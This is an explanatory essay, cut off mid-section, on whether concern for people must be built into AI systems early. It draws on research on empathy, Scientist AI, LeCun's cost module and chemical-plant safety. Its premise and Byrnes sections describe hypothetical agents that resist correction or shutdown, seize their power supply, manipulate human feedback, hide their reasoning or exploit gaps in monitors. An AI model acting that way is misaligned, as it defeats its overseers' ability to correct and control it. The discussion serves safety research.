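# Whether safety must be built into AI systems early because it cannot be added later

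## The claim, its terms and the argument for it

Some AI researchers argue that concern for people must be built into an AI system early in its development, because nobody will be able to add it once the system is highly capable. They disagree about how to produce such concern and how soon it will be too late. They all worry that developers are building systems that predict the world, and the people in it, more and more accurately, while leaving what those systems pursue to be corrected later.

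Suppose a robot turns bedridden patients in a nursing home. It has learned from thousands of patients how a stiff hip moves, and it correctly predicts that a forty-second turn will cause one woman sharp pain and that a ninety-second turn will not. It still turns her quickly, because its makers scored it on turns completed per hour and did not count pain. If the home later deducts points for every complaint, the robot can use the same accurate prediction to turn her quickly only when she is too drowsy to complain.

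### The basic terms

Such a robot is an agent. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as anything that takes in observations through sensors, selects an action and carries it out. The agent's policy is the mapping from observations to actions. Its world model predicts what will happen, including what people will do and feel, so the agent can use it to simulate actions before taking them. The reward function scores outcomes, and so determines what a learning agent comes to pursue.

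A planning agent combines these parts at the moment of choice. It runs each available action through the world model, scores the predicted results with the reward function, and takes the action with the best expected score. In symbols, it picks the action *a* for which the sum

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R(s′)

is largest, where *s* is the present situation, *s′* a situation that may follow, P the probability that the world model gives to it, and R its reward. The woman's pain is in the nursing-home robot's P and missing from its R. Many systems never plan in this explicit way. Training adjusts their policy directly until it tends to earn reward, and the result is closer to a habit than to a calculation.

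Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a neural network (a web of numerical connections, called weights, which training adjusts) learns from an enormous body of general data, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. The result is a base model. The later, smaller stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers like the ones they approve of. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, argues that RLHF shapes behaviour mainly at the surface and leaves the model's underlying reasoning opaque.

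The remaining terms come from psychology. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another feels, and affective empathy is being moved by it. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, distinguish both from empathic concern, the desire to promote the other's well-being. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) simulated the difference between cognitive and affective empathy using homeostatic agents, whose basic drive is to keep internal variables such as energy within a viable range. Agents that could only observe a partner's need, as in cognitive empathy, did not help. Agents helped only when the partner's internal state was coupled to their own, so that the partner's need disturbed their own state too.

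### Who makes the claim, and what they say about timing

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Science Robotics* that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising feelings and performing suitable responses, has overlooked affect, and so promotes "sociopathic" behaviour. A sociopath in this sense reads other people well but feels little for them. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, a co-author, told Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026), that an empathic AI "must do more than decode the internal states of others" and has to plan as if their harm were happening to itself. The comparison has become common enough in the press that Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, examines it as a philosophical question, starting from the lack of moral emotions that AI agents and psychopaths share. On timing, Christov-Moore and colleagues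 point to the accelerating powers of AI and the danger of irreversible decisions, by which they mean that the harm a machine may do could be permanent, rather than that the machine's own character could be.

The 2025 paper, by a partly overlapping group, is more definite about sequence. Christov-Moore and colleagues fear that scaling (the growth of AI systems in size and capability) may come before artificial agents have faced the vulnerability and mortality that all living things share. Those agents' motives could then be "fundamentally alien", whereas agents shaped by vulnerability from the outset would have drives that people can recognise. The researchers do not say that exposing a finished system to vulnerability would fail.

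Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, which is about superalignment, the problem of keeping systems much smarter than humans in line with human intentions. They want developers to treat present AI like a child and instil a sense of self and empathy now. They write that only action at the early stage, while "AI remains controllable", can make alignment last as systems advance. They borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. Gorillas have no effective way to shape human conduct, but Zeng and colleagues think humans still have an opportunity to shape the machines. They would also keep outside supervision, and they consider both it and the instilled qualities indispensable.

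Minai (2025) gives a more pessimistic version of the argument in *Bounded Alignment*. If artificial agents become much more intelligent than people, he writes, people may be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours. He wants training to include ethical principles from the beginning, in stages matched to the agent's growing abilities. One of his examples is that owners house-train a dog before its choices of behaviour become too complex. He does not expect early teaching to guarantee good conduct, because even deeply embedded values may fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people. He hopes at most for conduct that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

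The proposed remedies differ too, and range from giving AI systems artificial bodies that can be damaged to Hewson's proposal to reward them for the satisfaction of others. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes a related argument that powerful planning agents will be ruthless by default.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from these works, the case for acting early has five premises.

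1. Understanding others does not bring concern for them. An agent can predict what people will do and feel without their good or bad state counting as good or bad for the agent. Albarracin and colleagues built this separation into simulated players of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player does best in any single round by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Each agent predicts its partner's next move and then minimises (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other, where the two G terms are the expected losses of the agent and of its partner, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the partner. With λ at 0, agents that learned to model their partners reached practically no mutual cooperation. When both players had a λ of 0.5, they cooperated in 83% of rounds, and at 0.7 in 99%. Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand, so their result makes the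 premise precise without settling whether a system that learns from human data would keep prediction and concern apart.

2. External safeguards weaken as capability grows. An external safeguard is a filter, monitor, permission or rule that someone enforces on a system from outside. Whoever designs it has to foresee what might go wrong, and Minai doubts that human foresight can keep up with an agent able to out-think its overseers. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist and another co-author of the 2023 paper, puts the difficulty down to flexibility. A model that can do useful things nobody anticipated, he told Crable, can also do harmful things nobody anticipated. Human feedback runs into a similar limit. Zeng and colleagues expect RLHF to fail with systems more intelligent than the people judging them, because those people can no longer supply good enough judgements.

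3. Training makes a system harder to change. This premise combines two ideas. One is that a network loses plasticity, the ease with which it can still learn something new. The other is that late training settles on top of earlier learning and leaves it in place. Minai's complaint is about the second. He likens post-training to civilising an adult whom wolves have raised, and thinks it worse than that, since the "wild" base model already has vast knowledge. He expects harmful tendencies to stay latent and to reappear in use, and he points to jailbreaks, the techniques by which users get a model past its safety training. Yet he also warns that an agent which goes on learning could lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour. Both warnings can hold only if later experience removes good values more easily than it puts them in, so the argument needs that asymmetry as well as a general loss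 of flexibility.

4. A capable agent resists change. An agent that pursues a goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because its changed self would pursue something else. The opposite disposition, to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible, is corrigibility. Zeng and colleagues suspect that truly superintelligent systems could resist their weaker teachers and would have no clear motive to remain "learners". Christov-Moore, Juliani and their co-authors concede that their own remedy might make matters worse here, since an agent with a drive to persist might resist being switched off. They answer that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be the greater danger.

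5. The industry commits to one design. Minai describes today's dominant approach as a set of generic architectures that learn narrow objectives, typically the prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that developers extend to new tasks and media while keeping the approach itself. He thinks safe general intelligence calls for something closer to an animal, with drives and a staged development. The premise adds an economic step to this description: as tools, chips, skills and money collect around the present design, the cost of moving to another one rises.

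If premise 1 is true, better prediction will not produce concern as a by-product, so someone has to build it in. If premise 2 is true, developers cannot rely on external constraints instead. Together, the two premises support the conclusion that a highly capable system needs an intrinsic safety property, meaning a feature of its own goals, motivation or structure that keeps it from doing harm without outside enforcement. They do not show that the property must be added early, because a developer who accepted both could still build the most capable system possible and install the property at the end. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are meant to rule out that plan. They lead to the idea of a window, a period in which people can establish the property with acceptable effort and expense and without effective resistance.

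### Four meanings of "adding it later"

A retrofit adds a safety property to a system after it has become capable, and the word covers four different things. Suppose the makers of the nursing-home robot discover that it hurts people. They could keep its network and train it further on examples of gentle handling. They could keep what it has learned about bodies and pain but change the reward function so that a patient's pain lowers the score. They could delete the network and retrain from scratch, with pain included in the score from the start. Or they might conclude that this kind of machine cannot be given any concern for people, in which case the whole industry would have to replace its dominant design.

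Language-model developers already use the mildest kind of retrofit, post-training. They train a base model further, and that model has most of its abilities before anyone has tried to shape its behaviour.

The last three premises are obstacles to different undertakings on this list.

| Retrofit | Premise 3: training makes a system harder to change | Premise 4: a capable agent resists | Premise 5: the industry commits to one design |
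|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Direct obstacle | Direct obstacle | No obstacle |
| Changed reward function | Obstacle for learned habits; much less for explicit planning | Direct obstacle | Obstacle only if the design has no suitable rule to change |
| Retraining from scratch | No obstacle: the new network has no past | Obstacle only if the old system can block its replacement | Obstacle if the property needs a different design |
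| Replacing the dominant design | No obstacle | Obstacle only if deployed systems can influence the choice | Direct obstacle |

The entry on changed reward functions depends on how the agent chooses. A planning agent that consults its reward function at every decision would choose the slow turn as soon as R included the woman's pain. A habitual policy shaped by past rewards has to be trained out of the quick turn, so the stiffness in premise 3 fully applies to it.

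The option of retraining from scratch is the hardest objection to answer for the claim that correction will be impossible. A developer who cannot change a finished network may still be free to delete it and train a new one, using the same data and engineering knowledge. This could be very expensive, but expense alone does not make correction impossible. To show impossibility, the argument needs either a strong form of premise 4, in which the system can prevent its own replacement, or premise 5, in which the industry no longer has a practical way to build anything else.

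The published statements on timing therefore describe more than one deadline. Zeng and colleagues write of AI that remains controllable, so their deadline is the point at which a system can resist control, whatever the state of its network. Minai's objection to civilising a base model applies to a single training run, and a new run would give developers another chance. The warning about scaling from Christov-Moore, Juliani and their co-authors could refer to the growth of one system or of the whole field. In the first case one company can repair the mistake by starting over, but in the second its competitors would have to start over as well.

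## What it means for safety to be built in

Chemical engineers faced the choice between controlling a hazard and designing it out decades before AI developers did, and they have precise terms for it. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, gave the lecture "What you don't have, can't leak", which he published the following year. He questioned the industry's habit of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material, and said engineers should remove hazards where they can before adding equipment to control them. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) treats the lecture as the first full statement of inherently safer design.

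### Inherently safer design

The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India is the standard example. The plant made its pesticides using methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. In 1984 water got into a large storage tank of it, and the resulting leak killed at least 3,000 people and permanently damaged the health of more than 100,000, according to NSPE, an American engineers' society. The plant was not making the chemical at the time. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, produced by one step of the process and used up by the next, and the operators kept a stock for convenience. If they had used it as they made it, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

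The National Research Council sorts safety measures into four tiers. An inherent measure removes or reduces the hazard itself, as when a plant replaces a flammable solvent with water. A passive measure, such as a dike around a tank, contains the hazard without acting. An active measure, such as a sprinkler, has to detect a problem and respond. A procedural measure relies on trained people following rules. Engineers disagree about which tier some measures belong in. A few would call a reactor inherently safer if it is strong enough to hold a runaway reaction, while others call it passive because the pressure still builds inside.

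Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, defines inherent safety strictly enough to exclude fire insulation. Insulation works without anyone switching it on, but it can fall off, or workers can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back. Using a material that cannot burn avoids this problem. The industry's definition likewise requires the reduction in hazard to be "permanent and inseparable".

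Inherent measures are easiest to adopt early, before engineers have chosen a process, built the plant and found customers who expect a particular product, but companies have also adopted them late. Kletz writes that after Bhopal, many firms drastically cut their stocks of methyl isocyanate and other hazardous intermediates. In 2009 Bayer announced an 80 percent cut in methyl isocyanate storage at its West Virginia plant, which the National Research Council describes as similar in design to the one at Bhopal. These firms could make the cuts late because they kept the stocks only for convenience. If the chemistry had required the stocks, the firms would have needed a different process.

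### Four places for a safety property

A property that prevents harm can be in an AI system's architecture (its parts and how they connect), in its reward function, in dispositions it has learned from data, or outside the system. The makers of the nursing-home robot could put gentleness in any of these places.

| Location | How the robot comes to turn patients gently | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
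| Architecture | The motor is too weak to turn anyone in less than ninety seconds | Rebuilding the machine |
| Reward function | A patient's pain lowers the score | Rewriting the score and retraining the habits it has shaped |
| Learned disposition | The robot has learned slow turns from examples | Further training, or a situation unlike the examples |
| Outside the system | A separate controller cuts the power when the arm moves too fast | Disconnecting the controller, or a harmful movement that it does not register |

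The weak motor, the score and the learned habit are intrinsic safety properties because they remain when the home disconnects everything it runs around the robot. The controller is an external safeguard. This distinction is about where a property is located, but people who want safety "built in" often also mean that it is hard to remove and that developers install it early. Neither follows from its location. The learned habit is inside the robot, yet a little retraining may erase it. A company can also add an external filter at the start of a project, or rewrite the reward function, which is internal, at the end. People who argue for acting early therefore have to show separately that the property must be internal and that nobody can add it late.

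Whether a safeguard is inside or outside the system also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Lu and Bengio (2026) note in *AI Safety* that engineers may be examining a bare model or an agent that already contains its own guardrails. Once they add further controls around either one, the whole assembly can count as the system at the next level. The robot's speed controller is outside its decision-making software but inside the product that the home buys. For the question of late correction, it makes sense to draw the boundary around the part that learns and chooses, since premises 3 and 4 are about how hard that part becomes to change.

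### Refusals, written principles and filters

When a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, it often does so because it learned to refuse in post-training. This refusal is intrinsic because it is stored in the model's weights and nobody has to enforce it, but it can be very narrow. If the nursing-home robot has learned to refuse the command "turn her quickly", it may still obey "finish the ward by six" and make the same quick turn, because it learned to refuse certain wording rather than to avoid causing pain. An intrinsic property can thus be either a reflex triggered by certain requests or a motive that influences every decision the system makes, and advocates of early action want the motive.

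Written principles are harder to classify as built in or added on. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that use them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own outputs against a written list of principles and revises them. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model learns to consult a written policy in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it answers, to decide whether to comply with a request. According to the paper, both methods make models more resistant to jailbreaks. The text is outside the model, but training on it changes the weights so that the model tends to follow it. If a developer only includes the text in the instructions sent with each request, removing it also removes the protection.

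Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that such a disposition is enough. A system with bad underlying drives could consult its principles and still reason its way to a "cleverly harmful" answer, much as people talk themselves into doing what they already want.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers enforce written principles from outside the main model, by checking its output and blocking whatever breaks the rules. The same written ban on helping with chemical weapons can therefore be an intrinsic property of one product and an external safeguard in another. Laukkonen and colleagues consider it an advantage of the constitution and the classifier that people can easily inspect and amend them. By the engineers' definition, being easy to amend would be a defect, because a rule that the operator can amend is not permanent. AI developers, like the engineers, have to worry that someone will remove a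 good protection, but they also have reason to worry about making a bad one permanent.

### LeCun's intrinsic cost module

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, would accept that risk. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches a planning agent whose basic drives are in a module that training cannot alter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the agent's six parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world and passes it to the world model. An actor proposes sequences of actions. A cost module rates the agent's discomfort in each state as a single number. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

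The cost module itself has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, for example from damage to the agent, a low battery or the breach of a coded rule. The critic can learn. It uses the stored history to predict how much intrinsic cost lies further ahead. To choose an action, the agent adds up the cost of every state along an imagined path,

C(s[0]) + C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]),

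where the world model predicts each state s[t+1] from the state before it and the action taken there. The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the smallest sum, carries out its first action and begins again. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) adds a way to turn plans into habits, by training a policy to reproduce the actions that planning has found best. A fixed cost would thus govern the agent's plans directly and its habits at one remove.

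LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. He suggests that the cost could fall when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans and rise when it perceives their pain, which would hard-wire a form of pro-social affective grounding. He later restated the idea in reply to Geoffrey Hinton's call for machines with nurturing instincts. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun's list of hard-wired guardrails included subservience to humans, empathy and simple rules such as "Don't run people over".

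Of the AI designs discussed here, this one comes closest to "permanent and inseparable", because the agent cannot rank two plans without using the module. But the module, though fixed, depends on parts that change. The configurator may adjust the cost from task to task, and the module's information about the world comes from perception and the world model, both of which learn. If they come to represent a person's pain in a new way, a module that cannot learn may no longer detect it.

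LeCun says where in an AI's design concern for people should go, but very little about what it should consist of. This is Steven Byrnes's main objection in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives that LeCun does list. An agent that wants to avoid an empty battery, and foresees that people might decline to recharge it, has a reason to get control of the power supply. The same reasoning applies to avoiding pain and to finding new things to explore. Removing the three drives would not help much, because curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn at all, and because an ordinary goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it similar reasons to seek power.

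Byrnes then sketches a way to build the kindly drives, though he admits he is guessing at what LeCun has in mind. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is around people, whether it is interacting with them, and whether they are joyful, praising it or in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of these scores, in which pain has a negative weight. The developers freeze this network and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

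An agent with this module could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds on a heroin drip, since they would deliriously thank it for the drug. Byrnes does not claim that it would do exactly this, but he expects some similar failure for two reasons. First, the frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people scored. An agent that scores well by watching films of happy people might start making its own, and discover that certain odd textures push the score far above anything a real person could produce. Second, the critic has to rate plans unlike anything in the agent's experience, and a planner that searches widely will tend to pick plans that the critic wrongly rates highly.

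He thinks a suitable module can exist, because most human brains contain some mechanism that makes them care about other people's welfare. But he says nobody knows what code to write. This also weakens the case for building safety in early, because a developer who hard-wires a bad guess makes it permanent.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is trying to build an AI system that has no goals, which would avoid the question of which goals to install. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this design as Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version. Bengio and his colleagues trace the danger to goals that developers never specified. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and training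 on human approval then rewards it for the effect its answers have on people.

In the first of the design's three stages, developers convert the training data into statements that are true or false. For example, "The product is safe" on a company's website becomes "the company stated on this date that the product is safe". Only measurements, proofs, program outputs and open hypotheses appear as plain claims about the world. The conversion is meant to let the system learn from what people say without adopting their beliefs or aims.

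The Predictor, which comes next, is a network that learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given a context and all the data. It has to explain why the company made its claim, and the possible explanations always include that the claim is true. Its training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no adjustment to the network may depend on the effects of its predictions once it is in use. If a forecast moves a market, developers may record the event as data for a later training run, but they may not use it to reward or select the present Predictor. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, compared such a system to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

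In the last stage, deployment, ordinary program code called a scaffold generates a possible answer or action and queries the Predictor for the probability that it would cause specified harms. If the predicted risk exceeds that of producing no output by more than a set margin, the system withholds the answer or action.

In the notation used for the nursing-home robot, the Predictor keeps P, the knowledge of what will hurt, and drops R. Scientist AI would therefore have an intrinsic safety property that involves no feeling. It would predict that a quick turn hurts the woman, but it would have no goal of sparing her pain or of increasing turns per hour. This is the closest AI comes to Kletz's slogan, since a system cannot act on a goal it does not have. Premises 1 and 2 together call for an intrinsic property, but it need not be concern, since Bengio and colleagues offer a different one.

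They back the proposal with a mathematical bound. For a given kind of harm, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most

C × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group that fits the training objective equally well. C is the most that training could accidentally multiply that share by. To use invented numbers, if R_shell were one in a million and C were a hundred, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that favours such coordination. They argue for both expectations but have not measured either quantity in a trained system.

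The bound covers only dangers that arise within the Predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of any agent that developers build on top. Bengio and colleagues also don't have a finished procedure for converting the data; they state only what it must achieve. Someone must also specify the harms that the scaffold checks for. This brings back part of Byrnes's problem in a milder form, since a person can read and correct a list of harms more easily than a frozen network.

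Bengio's organisation, LawZero, plans to test both building safety in and adding it later. It intends to train small models from scratch by the new method, and to retrain existing models to behave more like Scientist AI. Retraining could quickly show whether honesty improves without severely reducing ability, but by Wiblin's account it loses the mathematical guarantees. The proof depends on a model's whole training history, so it does not cover a model that has already learned to imitate people.

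### Do external safeguards weaken as capability grows?

Laukkonen and colleagues state premise 2 in its most sweeping form. They draw a curve on which external methods lose force as an agent's intelligence rises, and stop working once the agent surpasses the collective intelligence of humanity. The curve illustrates their argument and plots no measurements. They compare the overseers to a chess novice trying to outmanoeuvre a grandmaster, and describe how each method could fail. Researchers may be unable to read a model's internal workings if it grows too complex or learns to disguise its reasoning. An agent may manipulate training that relies on human feedback. Fixed rules work in narrow tasks, but in open-ended ones an agent can find cases the rules don't cover.

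The list mixes external controls with methods that change the model itself. Human feedback comes from outside the model but trains a disposition into it. If that disposition fails in a very capable system, the failure counts against intrinsic properties as much as external ones. The chess comparison also assumes that a capable system would oppose its overseers, which is the subject of premise 4.

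A better argument for the premise is that a more capable agent searches through more plans and so finds more gaps in any fixed check, even if it isn't hostile. Suppose a filter misses one harmful plan in ten thousand. If an agent considers ten harmful plans, the filter will almost certainly block them all. If it considers a million, about a hundred will get through, and an agent that simply takes the best-scoring plan that passes may well take one of those.

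This argument supports premise 2, but it also applies to some checks inside the system. Byrnes's frozen network is a fixed check, and the agent finds a gap in it when it finds the odd textures. So moving a check inside does not protect it from a system that searches for gaps in it. A system is safer if it has no reason to search, either because it has no goal that a gap would serve, as Bengio hopes, or because its goal is the patient's actual comfort, which a false reading would not improve.

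Laukkonen and colleagues hope for something like the second. They propose to give AI a "Wise World Model" shaped by four Buddhist principles: mindfulness, emptiness (the recognition that goals and concepts are provisional), non-duality (a loosening of the boundary between self and other) and boundless care. Initial training would instil this model, and they expect it to sustain itself after people can no longer enforce anything. But in their experiment they only prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reflect on the principles, and its performance improved on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Since a prompt is an external instruction, the improvement shows that an external method helped a model of that generation, but not whether the principles would last inside a more capable one.

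External safeguards can also become more capable, just as the novice in the chess comparison could use a chess engine. Bengio first intends to use the Predictor to guard other companies' agents, where it would be an external safeguard with an intrinsic property of its own. Lu and Bengio add a way to make monitoring harder to evade. The monitor receives a copy of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, never queries the agent or writes anything the agent can read, and reports to people by a separate route.

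They recommend combining safety within the model with controls around it. Chemical engineers reached the same view about their plants. Kletz calls his own principles "aims, not panaceas", and the National Research Council warns that a design that removes one hazard may introduce another, so a plant still needs measures from the other tiers.

A second layer of protection adds more when it fails for different reasons than the first. If a model's learned refusals fail on one harmful request in a hundred, and a filter misses one harmful answer in a hundred, then only one request in ten thousand gets past both, provided the failures are unrelated. If the wording that gets past the model also gets past the filter, the filter adds almost nothing. This is a concern when both are language models with similar training, and Wiblin reports Bengio's worry that today's monitors may themselves be deceptive.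 But developers can add a filter or monitor to a finished system without changing its weights, which they can't do with a motive inside the model. If that protection works for a year, they have a year to train a better replacement.

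## Whether understanding people leads an agent to care about them

Premise 1 is that an agent can predict what people will do and feel without caring what happens to them. Writers who call AI systems sociopathic borrow from research on psychopathy, a disorder that combines a marked lack of empathy and guilt with antisocial and often violent behaviour. This research supports the premise, but understanding people and caring about them are less separate in humans than the comparison implies.

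### Knowing and caring in psychopathy

Blair (2005) argues in *Responding to the emotions of others* that the word "empathy" covers several abilities that depend on partly separate brain systems. They include cognitive empathy, also called theory of mind, and affective empathy, which Blair calls emotional empathy.

Three of four studies that had tested theory of mind in people with psychopathy found no impairment. The fourth found one, but it used a rating scale that is not a typical measure of theory of mind. However, adults with psychopathy and children with psychopathic tendencies had weaker bodily responses to sad faces than other people did. Blair found nearly the reverse in autism, with clear difficulty in representing what others think but little evidence of a weaker response to what they feel. Since each ability can be impaired while the other is mostly intact, neither seems to produce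 the other automatically.

According to Blair, a sad or fearful face works on most people like a mild punishment. A child who pushes another child and sees him cry learns to avoid pushing, because the amygdala, a brain structure involved in learning from reward and punishment, links the act to the distress. In the notation used for the nursing-home robot, a typical child's R includes other people's distress. A child with psychopathic tendencies has most of the same information in P, but much less of it reaches R.

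People with psychopathy have incomplete information about what others feel, though. In all but one of the studies that Blair reviews, people with psychopathy or psychopathic tendencies were worse at recognising fear, but none found them worse at recognising anger, happiness or surprise. Later brain-scanning studies also linked psychopathic traits to less accurate judgements of what another person would feel. Someone who isn't moved by fear may have less reason to learn what it looks like, or may lack a cue that others use to detect it.

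In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues examined whether the emotional reaction is missing in psychopathy or present but inactive. They scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 control subjects. According to Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, the participants watched short films in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. They first watched as they would watch a favourite film, then watched again while trying to feel what the people in the films felt. They also experienced similar touches themselves, so that the researchers could compare watching a touch with feeling one.

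When the participants simply watched the people on screen, the brain regions that respond to first-hand touch were less active in the offenders than in the control group. The difference shrank markedly when the researchers asked everyone to feel with the people they were watching. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review of such research, interprets this to mean that adults with psychopathy can represent another's feelings but do not do so unprompted. The review calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the evidence is purely neural.

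An instruction to take another's perspective did not have the effect that Meffert's instruction had when Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 imprisoned men for *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. Of these men, 37 scored high on a standard psychopathy checklist, 44 in the middle and 40 low. The high scorers' brains responded typically when they imagined a bodily injury happening to themselves, but atypically when they imagined it happening to someone else. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, psychopathic offenders who watched violent scenes had stronger responses than controls in several regions, including the insula, which is also active when people feel pain themselves. A weak spontaneous response is not unique to psychopathy. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss data suggesting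 that people with autism also respond more normally when instructed to.

Brain activity is a poor measure of concern, since a person can register a victim's pain vividly and enjoy it. But if Meffert's interpretation is right, a mind can have a mechanism for sharing others' feelings and seldom use it. That would be relatively good news for anyone hoping to correct an AI system late, because changing when a mechanism operates may be easier than building one.

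### A number for concern

The weight λ that Albarracin and colleagues gave their simulated players makes it possible to calculate how much concern a considerate act requires. Each player chooses the action with the lowest weighted loss,

G_social = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

Suppose the nursing-home robot has two options. The quick turn, A, has a loss of 2 for the robot and 10 for the patient. The slow turn, B, has a loss of 4 for the robot and 3 for the patient. Then

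G_social(A) = 2 + 8λ

G_social(B) = 4 − λ.

At λ = 0 the scores are 2 and 4, and the robot picks the quick turn. With a better world model, the robot might learn that the patient's loss is really 50, but it would still pick the quick turn because it multiplies that loss by zero. With the original figures, the two scores are equal when 9λ = 2, so the robot switches to the slow turn once λ exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22.

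The robot loses 2 by turning slowly and spares the patient 7, so it turns slowly when λ is greater than 2/(2 + 7), or 2/9. More generally, an agent will give up *c* to spare another agent *b* when λ is greater than c/(c + b).

The same rule explains most of the results in the prisoner's dilemma that Albarracin and colleagues simulated. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two betrayers get 1 each, and a lone betrayer gets 5 while its victim gets nothing. If the partner is going to betray, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so the agent cooperates only if λ exceeds 0.2. If the partner is going to cooperate, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3, so λ has to exceed 0.4. An agent that looks one round ahead will therefore betray either partner if its λ is below 0.2 and, apart from some randomness in its choices, cooperate with either if its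 λ is above 0.4. Its prediction of the partner's move affects its choice only when λ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

Learning from a partner's past moves did not make agents with a λ of 0 cooperate, but it increased cooperation slightly where concern was already near the threshold. When an agent with a λ of 0.4 faced a partner with a λ of 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%.

Fixed concern could also leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that betrayed it in every round, and it earned nothing while the partner earned 5 a round. The agent predicted the betrayals almost perfectly, but this knowledge did not change the weight it gave the partner's payoff.

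Knowledge alone can produce considerate behaviour when the other party is able to retaliate. An agent with a λ of 0.3 played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move. It cooperated in 47% of rounds when it looked one round ahead and in 95% when it looked two rounds ahead, because it could then foresee the retaliation. Looking further ahead changed little against partners whose next move did not depend on the agent's. This kind of cooperation requires a partner who can retaliate, which a drowsy patient cannot do.

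The separation in these simulations follows largely from their design. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that any architecture that keeps its model of the partner separate from the weight it gives the partner's outcomes should produce the same result. A designer can also tie the two together. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the robot shares the human's reward function by definition but has to infer what that function is. Understanding the human better therefore directly improves what the robot does for that person.

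### Agents that share a partner's hunger

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested agents that learn by trial and error. The paper builds on simulations they first reported in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*.

The simplest of their three environments imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and cannot get any on its own. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 0.1 probability of dropping to low, and it stays there until it eats. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

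A homeostatic agent's drive, D, measures how far its internal state is from the desired one. Here D is about 0.05 at high energy and about 3 at low energy, and the agent earns reward whenever D falls. Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. One knew only its own energy. Another could also observe the Partner's energy, which is cognitive empathy. A third could not observe it, but had the Partner's drive added to its own at half weight:

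D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner.

This is affective empathy in the simulation. The last kind had both the information and the coupling.

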